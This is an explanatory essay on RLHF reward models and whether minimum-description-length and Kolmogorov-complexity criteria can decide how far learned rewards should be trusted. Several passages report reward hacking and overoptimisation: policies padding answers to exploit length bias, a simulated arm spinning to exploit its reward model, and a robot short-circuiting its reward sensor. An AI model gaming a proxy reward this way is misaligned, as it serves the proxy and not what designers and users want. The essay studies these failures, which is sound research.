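# Complexity Criteria for How Far Learned Reward Models Should Generalise

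## Reward models, limited feedback and three questions about when to stop

A reward model is a function, usually a fine-tuned neural network, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating the answer. Language model developers use reward models because much of what they want from a chatbot is hard to write as a formula, but people can often recognise it when comparing two answers. Developers collect human judgements on a limited set of answers, fit a reward model to those judgements, and use its scores to train a second system, the policy, which writes the answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

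A trained policy produces many answers that nobody has judged. The reward model scores these too, but the human feedback provides no direct check on those scores. Some researchers hope developers could use a measure of complexity, such as the number of bits needed to state a rule, to decide how far to trust the scores. That hope involves three separate questions.

### From comparisons to scores

Most feedback takes the form of comparisons: an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and attach a new one that outputs a single number. Write r(a) for the number it gives to answer a. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two such scores into a probability:

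P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that a judgement will favour a with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the human choice. In the worked case, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked a and 1.31 if the annotator picked b. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it.

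The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single reward. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption, since annotators may want different things. Even a perfect fit may therefore not represent any one person's wishes, though this matters less for what follows than the shortage of data.

The policy comes next. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The common objective is

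expected reward − τ × KL(policy, reference policy)

Here the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference policy, typically the model before this stage, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without the second term the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

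### Two rules that fit the same judgements

Suppose people have compared pairs of answers to factual questions, and two rules are on offer as explanations of their choices.

Rule A: prefer the longer answer.

Rule B: prefer the correct answer, and the more complete of two correct ones.

| Pair of answers | Higher under rule A | Higher under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct, against short and wrong | the long one | the long one |
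| Full and correct, against brief and correct | the full one | the full one |
| Long and wrong, against short and correct | the long one | the short one |
| Two wrong answers of different length | the longer one | neither |

In a data set made up mostly of the first two kinds of pair, the rules nearly always agree. There is reason to expect such data because, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer. The rules conflict on long, wrong answers.

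Real data also favour rule A, though less strongly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that rule A alone would have predicted the preferred answer 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three open data sets, compared with 50% for guessing.

The case in the third row of the table does occur with reward models. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. A published reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer that named quantum superposition, and 4.66 to a longer answer that wrongly named quantum entanglement. Read as Bradley-Terry scores, these numbers imply that people would choose the wrong answer about 54% of the time.

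The RM-Bench benchmark measures this sort of case. It pairs correct with incorrect answers and varies their style independently, from concise to detailed to detailed with formatting. On Easy pairs the correct answer has the richer style, on Normal pairs the styles match, and on Hard pairs the wrong answer has the richer style. A model that followed only rule A would score close to 100% on Easy and close to 0% on Hard, while one that followed rule B would score 100% throughout. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on a standard public data set and measured 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. So the network had learned something between the two rules, and on Hard pairs, where the rules conflict, it scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

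### Why finite feedback leaves cases open

A better fit would not have settled the matter. Take any reward function r that fits the comparisons, and let g be a function that equals zero on every answer the annotators saw and takes any values on other answers. Then r + g gives the same probability for every comparison in the data, so it fits exactly as well as r. There are infinitely many choices of g. If the annotators never judged a wrong answer of more than 2,000 words, one choice gives all such answers a huge bonus, and the data cannot rule it out.

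Some of this freedom is harmless. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the rankings nor the trained policy. Problems arise when functions agree on the judged answers but rank the unjudged ones differently. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls it reward confusion when limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives. A common example of the same kind of confusion comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained there can confuse running to the right with getting the coin, as *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts.

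Theorists ask whether unlimited feedback would make a reward identifiable. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a reward as identifiable if infinite, exhaustive comparisons would suffice to recover it or a behaviourally equivalent one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) reports that such comparisons completely determine the optimal policy if people see everything relevant and choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. That result depends almost entirely on the comparisons being exhaustive. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) considered a reward learned in one environment and used in another. They conclude that no guarantee is available when the two environments let an agent reach very different states. The learned reward then depends mostly on the learning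 algorithm's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one solution rather than another when the data allow both.

In the data set with the weakest bias towards length that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, yet the trained reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When they tracked individual comparisons through training, they found that the model stayed unsure about most of them, and that its confident predictions, including its confident mistakes, largely followed length. They suggest that this is because a small set of easy, length-biased examples dominates what the model learns.

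Wang and colleagues retrained a reward model on the same preference pairs, changing only how much each pair counted. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, accuracy on its Easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall average barely changed. The same human judgements can therefore support noticeably different reward models. However, Wang and colleagues computed the new weights from the model's losses on RM-Bench, where the correct answers were already known, rather than from those judgements.

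### Fit, scope and optimisation

The intended reward is the reward function that the designers would endorse for every case, including those never judged. A proxy reward is the one a policy optimises, and it agrees with the intended reward only in part. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases it is used on. Regularisation is any penalty or limit that makes training favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Weight decay, a common form, penalises large parameters. Early stopping means ending training before the objective has reached its optimum, and developers can apply it to the reward model, the policy or both.

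The fit question is when a developer should stop accepting more complex rules as explanations of the feedback. Rule A is crude and leaves some human choices unexplained. Rule B explains more of them but takes longer to state. Even more complex rules explain every choice, for example B plus a list of exceptions for each time a tired annotator clicked the wrong button.

The scope question is which unjudged cases the learned rule should apply to. If annotators compared answers of 50 to 300 words about geography and history, should the reward model also score a 3,000-word answer, or a mathematical proof? The model could instead leave such cases unscored, or pass them to a person.

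The optimisation question is how far to train a policy against the learned reward. Under rule A, a little training might well improve a terse policy by making its answers fuller. Much more training produces padding, and at some point the intended reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

If the learned reward matched the intended reward everywhere, these questions would reduce to one. A developer could then apply the learned reward to any case and train as hard as the budget allowed. No finite set of comparisons can establish such a match, and without a match, answering one question does not answer the others.

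Suppose the fit question has a good answer, and the reward model follows rule B on every judged pair. Rule B still only summarises what people wanted in the cases they saw. If a user asks how to get through a neighbour's locked door unnoticed, the correct and complete answer may be the worst one available, and comparisons about geography gave nobody a reason to add an exception. Suppose the scope question has an answer too, and developers use the reward model only on prompts like those in the data. The prompts are then familiar, but the answers may not be, because they come from the policy and training changes them. Stopping the policy early does not fix a bad rule either. Even without any policy training, a developer who uses rule A to choose the best of eight drafts will get the long wrong one whenever it is among them.

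The experiment that most clearly separates fit from the other questions used simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons of a robot arm reaching for a target. A known reward function generated the labels, so they could check the learned reward against the true one. They used weight decay and stopped training once the loss on held-out comparisons had not improved for ten passes through the data. The reward model predicted 96.6% of fresh test comparisons correctly, but a policy trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy had learned to fold the arm and spin very fast. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the comparisons, and none of the recorded movements was nearly as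 fast.

The reward model in that experiment fit its data very well by ordinary standards. It failed because optimisation caused a distribution shift, driving the arm into states absent from the reward model's training data, where its scores were far too high. A better fit did not reliably help either. In other runs, Tien and colleagues found that reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. These were small networks on small tasks, so the experiment shows that the gap can be very wide, but not how wide it is for a language model.

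Singhal and colleagues saw a milder version in language models. On WebGPT, a question-answering data set, policy training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When they compared answers of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers.

### Why complexity looks like a candidate

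Asking people about more long, wrong answers is the obvious way to distinguish rule A from rule B, and it works if someone suspects that length matters and can afford to collect the judgements. Wang and colleagues describe a recent effort that selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million to make reward models more robust to length and formatting. Correcting for length directly is cheaper but can overcorrect, because length carries some information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Collecting more judgements would not distinguish the two rules on questions where annotators cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

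A complexity criterion needs no further human judgements. Anyone with a rule, the data already collected and a fixed way of writing rules down can measure how long the rule is and count the human choices it leaves unexplained. We might use these measurements to decide when to stop adding exceptions and, more speculatively, which new cases to trust the rule on or when to end training.

A complexity criterion is still subject to the argument about r + g. If the comparisons leave a case open, only an assumption from outside them can settle it, and preferring simple rules means assuming that the intended reward is simple in the relevant sense. The running example already casts doubt on that assumption, since rule A is the shorter of the two to state and a criterion based on brevity alone would choose it. Any defensible criterion has to penalise a rule for its mistakes as well as its length, with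 both penalties on a common scale.

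## Minimum description length applied to human preferences

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle (MDL) in 1978. Under MDL, the best explanation of some data is the rule that gives the shortest complete description of them, measured as the bits needed to state the rule plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Rule A's brevity therefore counts in its favour, and every human choice it fails to predict counts against it.

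### Regularity as compression

The principle starts from the observation that some strings of symbols can be described more briefly than others. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s. A program can use this imbalance to shorten the description, but it must still specify where the 1s fall, which takes about 7,200 bits.

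The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed general-purpose language, that prints the string and halts. Nannen (2010), in *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length*, shows by counting that fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. So when someone finds a short description of some data, it is unlikely to be due to luck.

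No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, because some shorter program might still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will halt. Practical versions of MDL therefore use a more limited language, in which it is possible to find the shortest description. As Grünwald says, these versions miss some regularities as a result.

### A two-part code for human choices

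The oldest form of MDL chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D given H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D given H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help.

To apply this to preferences, imagine sending a list of human choices to someone who already has the pairs of answers. (Leave out pairs of two wrong answers, on which rule B names no winner.) The sender first transmits a rule. The receiver applies it to every pair and gets a predicted choice for each. The sender then transmits the corrections: how many predictions were wrong, and which ones. With n comparisons there are n + 1 possible numbers of errors, and k errors can fall in C(n, k) different sets of positions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The total is

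L(rule) + log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, k)

In an invented example, rule A takes 10 bits to state and mispredicts 10% of the human choices, while rule B takes 40 bits and mispredicts 2%. Over 50 comparisons, A makes 5 errors. Stating the number of errors takes log₂ 51, or 5.7 bits, and stating which comparisons A mispredicts takes log₂ 2,118,760, or 21.0 bits.

| Comparisons | Rule | Bits for the rule | Errors | Bits for the errors | Total |
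|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | 10 | 5 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| 50 | B | 40 | 1 | 11.3 | 51.3 |
| 100 | A | 10 | 10 | 50.6 | 60.6 |
| 100 | B | 40 | 2 | 18.9 | 58.9 |

After 50 comparisons, MDL selects rule A. Using rule B takes more than the 50 bits needed to send the choices without a rule. After 100 comparisons, rule B gives the shorter description by 1.7 bits. At these error rates, each further comparison takes about a third of a bit more to encode under A than under B, so the difference offsets B's extra 30 bits after roughly 95 comparisons.

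The same bit count also keeps MDL from favouring a rule that explains every pair. Suppose B's two remaining errors are slips by a tired annotator, and someone proposes the rule "B, except for these two pairs". Naming the two pairs in the rule takes 12.3 bits, the same number it saves in the corrections, so the total description is no shorter. An exception shortens the description only if it is general enough to remove more error bits than it takes to state. For data of this kind, MDL is a good way to decide how closely a rule should fit.

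But this depends on the data containing pairs where the rules conflict. Without such pairs, A and B would make the same errors, and B's total description length would still be 30 bits longer than A's after a million comparisons.

### Code lengths as prior weights

Any such code can be interpreted in terms of probability. The receiver has to know where one codeword ends and the next begins, so no codeword may be the start of another. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 meet this condition. Their lengths L are 1, 2 and 2, so their values of 2^(−L) are ½, ¼ and ¼, which add up to 1. In any code of this kind, these values add up to at most 1, a result known as the Kraft inequality. A code for rules therefore gives each rule a prior weight of 2^(−L), which represents how plausible the rule is before anyone has judged anything. Rule A has a prior weight of 1 in 1,024 and rule B has one of about 1 in 1.1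 trillion, so A starts out about a billion times more plausible.

The correction code gives the data the same probability as a Bayesian model in which every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, so the totals in the table can be converted to odds. After 50 comparisons the odds are about 25,000 to 1 in favour of A, and after 100 they are about 3.3 to 1 in favour of B.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Nannen presents this as a modern form of Occam's razor, in which the simplest explanation is the most likely to be true. Grünwald rejects that reading for MDL. He regards the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy for small samples, not a belief that the world is simple, and a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. In his example, the data follow an exponential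 curve but the learner may only use polynomials, so no available hypothesis is correct. MDL picks a low-degree polynomial when there are few data points and higher degrees as more arrive, and its choices approach the true curve. A complicated polynomial fitted to ten points would probably have predicted badly.

Grünwald's defence suits human preferences better, since few people think those preferences are simple. But he makes it for predictions of future data from the same source. In his example, the inputs always lie between −1 and 1, and the convergence holds only within that range.

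### Who chooses the language?

The lengths of 10 and 40 bits were stipulated, and everything so far depends on them. In a programming language, rule A is a call to a function that counts words. Rule B has to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and a program written from scratch to do that would have to contain a vast store of facts. Forty bits is only reasonable if the language already has a word for "correct". Conditional Kolmogorov complexity can allow for this, because it is the length of the shortest program when some other object is supplied as input and its length isn't counted. A pretrained language model could be that input, but then every length would depend on which model it is.

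Grünwald calls the choice of L(H) a problem for the two-part code, because a hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. Refined MDL, the later version of the theory, reduces the freedom. It groups hypotheses into a model, for example "rule A with some error rate", and gives the whole model a single code. The description length of the data is then the length under the best-fitting member of the model, plus a charge for the model's flexibility:

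complexity of the model = log₂ of the sum, over every possible data set, of the highest probability any member gives to that data set

A model that can fit many different data sets well is complex, even if its equation is short. Grünwald illustrates this with Stevens' and Fechner's laws from psychophysics, which relate physical to perceived intensity and have two free parameters each. Yet when Myung and colleagues generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted them better 67% of the time. Refined MDL penalises Stevens' law more, regardless of how the equations are written.

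Refined MDL treats rules A and B as equally complex. Each has one unknown number, its error rate, so both get the same penalty of 3.7 bits at 100 comparisons. If they were the only two candidates, a developer could give them equal weight, at one bit each, and the evidence would clearly favour B after 50 comparisons. The 30-bit gap reflects a much longer list of possible rules. An infinite list cannot give every rule the same weight, so somebody has to decide which rules come early.

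Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, openly reintroduce some of the choice by having the user supply a weighting of the hypotheses, which they call a luckiness function. Without it, the complexity just defined is infinite for almost every standard model whose outcomes have no upper limit. Choices between two answers avoid this problem, but a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of n choices perfectly has a complexity of n bits, exactly the number needed to send the choices with no model. A more useful result needs a finer measure of a neural network's complexity.

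The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known illustration of how simplicity depends on the choice of language. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are grue" only to speakers who have the word "green". In a language whose basic words are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a date.

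The same trick works for preferences. Suppose annotators never saw an answer of more than 2,000 words. Call an answer "corrong" if it is correct and at most 2,000 words long, or wrong and longer than that. The rule "prefer the corrong answer, and the more complete of two corrong ones" agrees with rule B on every judged pair and reverses it on every pair of longer answers. In a language where "corrong" is a basic word, this rule takes about 40 bits and rule B needs an extra clause.

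The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which states that for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a given string differ by at most a constant c that does not depend on the string. This holds because a program in one language can run in the other when preceded by an interpreter, and c is the length of that interpreter. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) explains that this is supposed to make the choice of language harmless, because the data override any difference in the starting weights after finitely many observations. The paper then derives an "adversarial corollary" that limits how much reassurance the theorem provides.

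The number of comparisons needed to offset a change of language is finite but can be large. Even a very compact interpreter takes well over 30 bits, so the theorem permits a change of language that adds 30 bits to rule B and none to rule A. After 100 comparisons, the totals become 60.6 bits for A and 88.9 for B, so B goes from 1.7 bits shorter than A to 28.3 bits longer. At the same error rates, B is shorter again by about 190 comparisons. Grünwald makes the general point that the theorem gives little guidance for small samples, where the selected hypothesis may depend on details of syntax.

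The problem is worse with "corrong". Rule B and its twin make the same errors on every judged pair, so the data can never overturn the advantage of whichever is shorter in the chosen language. The invariance theorem bounds differences in length, but it does not guarantee that two languages lead to the same predictions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes the choice of machine as widely seen as a main challenge for the theory.

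Defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer the worry that its predictions depend on the choice of language by pointing to agreement in the long run, and the worry that it is uncomputable by pointing to approximations that a computer can run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that they cannot rely on both answers together, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal method. For a reward model, description length is useful once developers have fixed a code for good reasons, and they need to fix it before they look at which rule it favours.

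### What the Occam bound guarantees

So far description length has ranked rules. It can also give a guarantee about a rule's error on new cases. The Occam bound applies to any list of rules in a fixed code. With probability at least 1 − d, every rule on the list satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

where K is the rule's length in bits, n is the number of comparisons, and the true error is the chance of mispredicting a fresh human choice. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, credit the bound to work by Blumer and colleagues in 1987.

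The proof starts with a single rule, fixed before anyone sees the data. The chance that its training error falls below its true error by more than e is at most exp(−2ne²). A developer will look at many rules, and one may have a low training error by chance, so the proof divides the permitted failure probability d among them, with a share of d × 2^(−K) for a rule of length K. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most d. Setting exp(−2ne²) equal to a rule's share and solving for e gives the square root. Because there can be so many long rules, each gets a small share and therefore a looser guarantee.

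For rule B, with K = 40 and d = 0.05, the added term is 0.39 at 100 comparisons and 0.039 at 10,000. For rule A it is 0.22 and 0.022. Adding the training errors of 2% for B and 10% for A gives guarantees at 100 comparisons of 0.41 for B and 0.32 for A. Someone choosing the rule with the best guarantee would therefore still pick A, although the two-part code has just switched to B. The guarantees cross only at about 450 comparisons, so between 95 and 450 these two reasonable uses of the same description lengths give different answers to the fit question. The bound is cautious because it holds in the worst case. For rules that make no training errors, there is a much tighter bound of (K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n, which for 40 bits is 0.31 at 100 comparisons and 0.003 at 10,000.

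All of this assumes that the comparisons and the new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The proof uses this assumption in its first step, which estimates a rule's true error from its training error. Nannen says this is the only assumption he makes about the cases to be predicted.

Rule B and its "corrong" twin both make two errors in 100 comparisons, so in a code where each takes 40 bits, both get the same valid guarantee of 0.41. The guarantees apply to a distribution that contains no answers over 2,000 words, so a rule's behaviour on such answers doesn't affect its true error. On those answers, the two rules give opposite verdicts whenever one answer is right and the other wrong.

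If a known fraction q of the new cases came from outside the original distribution, and the rest from inside it, the strongest guarantee would be an error of at most (1 − q) times the old bound, plus q. For rule B after 10,000 comparisons, the old bound is 0.059. With q = 0.3 it becomes 0.34, and with q = 1 it becomes 1, which any rule satisfies. A developer can't work out q from the description length, and training a policy on the reward model changes q. The bound therefore sets no limit on scope and only limits the error of a short rule within a given scope.

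### Shorter rules that fail outside the training cases

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that, under some conditions, the preference for short rules itself causes failure outside the training distribution. This is a stronger result than the lack of a guarantee there, which leaves open whether short rules tend to do well anyway.

Their idealised learner takes cases with noiseless labels and returns the shortest rule that fits all of them. Rule length can be measured in any code that obeys the Kraft inequality. They call a rule a shortcut if it fits the training cases and is shorter than the intended rule. In one example, the intended rule accepts strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training cases are all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and listing those two can be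 shorter than stating the general rule. The learner then returns the list, which rejects 000111 and every longer string it should accept.

The main theorem concerns what a learner can read. Yang and colleagues compare two ways for a language model to work through a problem with subproblems. In ordinary chain of thought, the model adds every step to one growing text and reads all of it. In a recursive model, each subproblem starts a fresh text that contains only that subproblem, and only the answer returns to the original text. The theorem assumes that the correct answer to a subproblem depends on the subproblem alone. It also assumes that some rule that reads the whole text fits the training data and is strictly shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the subproblem. It follows that the shorter rule gets at least one training case right in its original context but wrong when the same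 subproblem stands alone.

If the short rule gave the same answers with the surroundings removed, applying it to the bare subproblem would give a fitting rule that reads only the subproblem and is no longer than the original, which contradicts the assumption that all such rules are longer.

The result assumes noiseless labels and a strict gap in length, and the gap cannot arise if the training data include each subproblem on its own. It guarantees one failure but does not give a failure rate. A learner can also fail without this gap, for instance because two rules are equally short. However, a rule that fits the training data and ignores the surroundings stays correct when a familiar subproblem appears in new surroundings. This guarantee does not cover subproblems that never appeared in training.

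Yang and colleagues also trained small, six-layer transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions, using either chain-of-thought or recursion. Both kinds of model were almost perfect on problems no longer than those in training. On problems between 2 and 2.5 times the maximum training length, the chain-of-thought model got 10.6% right and the recursive model 98.6%. In six further experiments, they added a cue to the surrounding text that matched the right answer throughout training, then broke the match. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from at least 99.7% to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and it gave the answer the cue indicated in 70% to 99% of cases. These experiments agree with the theorem but are not instances of it, because the networks were trained by gradient descent and nobody computed the shortest fitting rule for them.

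The theorem as stated does not cover human preferences, because they are noisy. Still, the data set in which rules A and B never conflict has the same structure. Length is part of the surroundings, it matches the judgements throughout training, and the rule that uses it is 30 bits shorter. Hiding the irrelevant text helped Yang and colleagues' learner, and that worked because they knew which text was irrelevant. A better complexity measure would not have helped. A reward model that read only an answer's factual claims could not learn to reward padding, but it also could not learn that people care about clarity, if they do.

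### When no available rule is true

The guarantees for MDL also usually assume that one of the candidate rules, together with its assumed pattern of errors, generated the data. Human judgements may violate this assumption. Grünwald and Langford found that without it, MDL can keep selecting a bad rule however much data it gets.

One version of the construction translates easily into comparisons. Suppose 30% of pairs are easy and 70% are hard. A good rule gets every easy pair right and 2 in 7 of the hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 20%. There is also an infinite numbered list of bad rules, each of which gets the easy pairs right but does no better than a coin toss on the hard ones, for an error rate of 35%.

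In a set of 1,000 comparisons, of which 700 are hard, any particular bad rule gets all 700 right with probability 2^(−700). But the list of rules is endless, so somewhere around entry number 2^700 a bad rule will get them all right by luck. Stating that rule's number takes about 700 bits, and it leaves no errors to correct. The good rule takes almost no bits to state, but correcting its 200 errors takes about 720. MDL therefore selects the lucky rule, which will be wrong on 35% of new pairs. More data do not help, because with 10,000 comparisons the lucky rule takes about 7,000 bits and the good rule about 7,200.

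The fault is that the code treats errors as equally likely on every pair, when all of the good rule's errors fall on hard pairs. If the receiver knew which pairs were hard, the sender could state the same 200 errors as positions among the 700 hard pairs instead of all 1,000. That would take about 600 bits, and the good rule would have the shorter total description.

Grünwald and Langford prove that the two-part code, and Bayesian inference with the matching prior, can settle on a rule whose error rate is up to 16 percentage points above the best available, as when the best rule errs 20% of the time and the chosen one almost 36%. The proof needs infinitely many rules and a code in which the length of the k-th rule grows slowly, at about log₂ k bits. The possible excess error shrinks if the code lengths grow faster, and it vanishes in the long run if the set of rules is small enough. Picking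 the rule with the best Occam bound avoids the problem, because its error rate approaches the best available with enough data.

The example is contrived, but later work found the same problem in ordinary settings. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted standard linear regressions, which assume constant noise, to data whose noise varied from case to case. As the sample grew, Bayesian inference assigned most of the probability to models with more and more variables. Grünwald and Roos add that even with a finite list of models, the method can choose very bad ones at quite large sample sizes before it recovers.

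Grünwald and van Ommen propose fixing this by raising the probability of the data to a power, usually below 1, and give a method for learning the power from the data. In a two-part code, this roughly means multiplying the code length for errors by that power. With a power of one half, the switch from rule A to rule B would come at about 187 comparisons instead of 95. The developer demands more evidence before accepting a more complex rule because each human choice carries less information than the original code attributed to it.

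The usual assumption that everyone's choices reflect a single reward may also be false. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) makes this assumption too. It is also built into reward models of the kind that *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes, because they have no input for who was judging.

The Bradley-Terry formula lets errors vary from pair to pair, since close scores imply near-random choices, but it cannot represent a divided population. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them c, b, a. Then 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer a to c. Score differences add up in the Bradley-Terry model, so a reward that matches the first two figures has to predict 69% for the third. No assignment of scores matches all three figures, and collecting more judgements from the same annotators will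 not change this.

Grünwald and Langford's theorem does not show that reward models fail in this way, because it covers rules that output a plain yes or no. They leave open whether it extends to real-valued outputs, such as those of neural networks. Still, a developer can no longer be sure that MDL will find the best available reward given enough feedback. In the divided population, even the best single ranking matches the majority's preferences and mispredicts 40% of the judgements.

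## Why simplicity cannot separate what people want from how they err

An annotator who usually picks the longer answer may value length, or she may want accurate answers and mistake length for thoroughness. Both accounts can predict the same choices, but only the first justifies training a policy to pad its answers. Description length, as used so far, selects a rule that predicts choices compactly, but it does not divide that rule into what the annotator wants and the errors she makes in pursuing it.

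Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a preference for simple explanations could separate what people want from how they err. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. They concluded that simplicity is not enough, though they proved only part of the case and argued informally for the rest.

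### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. The reward R gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, which here means a rule fixing what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. If π is the person's actual policy, a pair (p, R) is compatible with it when

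p(R) = π

The observer knows the person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This removes the shortage of data that caused the earlier problems. π also includes anything the person would say about their own wishes, because speaking is an action.

Dana, for example, drinks coffee every morning and says every evening that she ought to stop. In one compatible pair, she wants coffee and the remark is an idle habit. In another, she wants to stop, but her planner is flawed and she gives in to temptation. The observer knows what she will drink and say every day of her life, but cannot tell from this which pair is right.

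By Theorem 1, for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Dana's behaviour is therefore compatible with a reward for coffee, for giving up coffee, or for collecting stamps.

A helper who guesses the wrong reward can do a lot of damage. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward signal may be false, such as a robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The regret of a policy is the best total reward available minus the total the policy earns. They prove that if the signal can be corrupted in any way at all, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to an unknown planner instead of an unknown corruption.

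A small example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a robot decides on each of ten mornings whether to make Dana coffee. Under one reward function she gains 1 for each coffee, and under the opposite one she gains 1 for each morning without it. If the robot makes k coffees, its regret is 10 − k under the first function and k under the second. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, which is half the worst possible regret of 10. Everitt and colleagues' proof pairs each reward function with its opposite in the same way.

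A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, saw little novelty in the regret theorem for this reason. The reviewer considered the result about simplicity the main contribution.

### Three degenerate explanations

Theorems of this kind give every hypothesis equal weight, and they usually no longer apply once simpler hypotheses count as more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the Kolmogorov complexity of each pair, then construct three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person.

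| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Dana | What a helper maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and drinks coffee anyway | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does | Preserve all her habits, including her mistakes |
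| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants anything but coffee and always picks the worst option | Keep coffee away from her |

All three pairs predict Dana's choices perfectly. In the greedy pair, for instance, coffee has a reward of 1 each morning and tea 0, so the planner picks coffee.

A short recipe turns any compatible pair into each of these pairs. Applying the planner to the reward gives π, which is then wrapped in a few standard instructions. For the indifferent pair, the instructions are "ignore the input and return π" for the planner and "return 0" for the reward. Another short recipe negates both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these recipes lengthens the shortest description of any pair by more than c bits. The definition excludes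 contrived languages, such as one in which a single symbol stands for the true pair, but leaves how small c must be to intuition.

Proposition 7 follows from the recipes. If the simplest compatible pair takes K bits to describe, applying the recipes to it gives each of the three degenerate pairs in at most K + c bits. For example, if K is a million and c is 50, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,050 bits, which is close to the minimum.

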